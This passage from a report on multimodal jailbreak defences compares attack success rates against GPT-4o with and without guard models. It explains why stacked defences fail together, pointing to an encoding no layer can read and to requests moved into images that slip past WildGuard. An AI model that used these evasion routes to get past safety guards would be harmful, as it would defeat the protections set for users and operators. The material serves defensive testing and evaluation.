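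The results for individual models are less certain. Human judges counted 20% of the attacks on GPT-4.1 as successful, while Llama Guard 3, used as an automated judge, counted 40%. The percentages are consistent with 40 requests per model, in which case the human judges would have counted 8 successes. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 36%.

Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4o with four defences, one at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful and, when the defence included a guard, passed the guard.

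| Defence on GPT-4o | ASR of the learning attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| LlavaGuard | 64.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.2% |
| AdaShield | 52.7% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 49.2% |

Each defence stopped some attacks, but about half or more still got through. The researchers had trained the attacker on GPT-4o without these defences and didn't adjust it to any of them. An attacker trained against Llama Guard 4 would probably do better. The attacker also succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Seed 2.0 without training on them, which suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses.

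### Why layers do not simply multiply

It seems natural to estimate the strength of several defences by multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks, the product is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. This is correct only if their misses are independent. In general, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

Here *M*<sub>1</sub> means that the first layer misses the attack, and *P*(*M*<sub>2</sub> | *M*<sub>1</sub>) is the chance that the second layer misses an attack that the first has missed. An attack that gets past the first layer is often more likely than most to get past the second, so this chance can be far above 20%.

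Suppose that 10% of attacks use an encoding that none of the three layers can read, and that each layer independently misses 11.1% of the remaining attacks. Each layer then misses 20% of all attacks, because 11.1% of the remaining 90% is another 10%. But 10.1% of attacks get past all three layers, about 13 times the 0.8% found by multiplying the three miss rates together. If the layers miss exactly the same attacks, 20% get past all three, and the second and third layers add nothing.

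The 10.1% applies only to a fixed mixture of attacks, and attackers have no reason to stick to that mixture. Once someone discovers the unreadable encoding in this example, they can use it every time, and all of their attacks will get past the three layers.

Tests with fixed attacks can make layers of defence look independent even when an attacker could easily defeat one of them. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested WildGuard, an average of 52% of disguised typed requests succeeded without the guard, and the guard let through about 71% of the requests it received. If the guard and the model failed independently, 37% of requests would succeed with both in place, which matches the average the researchers measured. But when they moved the requests into images, the guard blocked none of them, leaving only the model's own refusals.

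The MML results in *OmniSafeBench-MM* show that many input defences share a blind spot. Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard, GuardReasoner-VL, JailGuard and CIDER each cut MML's success rate by no more than about 2% in relative terms. Even if each defence kept its proportional effect when combined with the others, using all five would lower the success rate only from 56.6% to about 53%. The service would run five checks, one of which has the VLM answer eight extra times, and get almost no protection from this attack.

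Layers that examine different evidence are a better choice. Llama Guard 4 did well against HIMRD, and MLLM-Protector did well against MML. If each blocks the same attacks in combination as it does alone, at most 1.27% of HIMRD attacks and 0.27% of MML attacks would succeed against the pair, but up to 14.87% of CS-DJ attacks would. An adaptive attacker would also look for other attacks that both miss. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones, though they still consider detectors useful for stopping less skilled attackers.

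More layers also mean more false alarms. If any of three guards can refuse a request, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the service may wrongly refuse up to 0.3% of them. A service can avoid this by refusing only when two guards agree, but then an attacker has to fool only one of the two.

Testers can look for attacks that several layers miss by recording every layer's verdict on every attack, even when an earlier layer has already blocked it. If two layers miss mostly the same attacks, replacing one of them may help more than adding a third. The testers should then start a new round of attacks on the changed system, since an attack that failed against the old combination may work against the new one.
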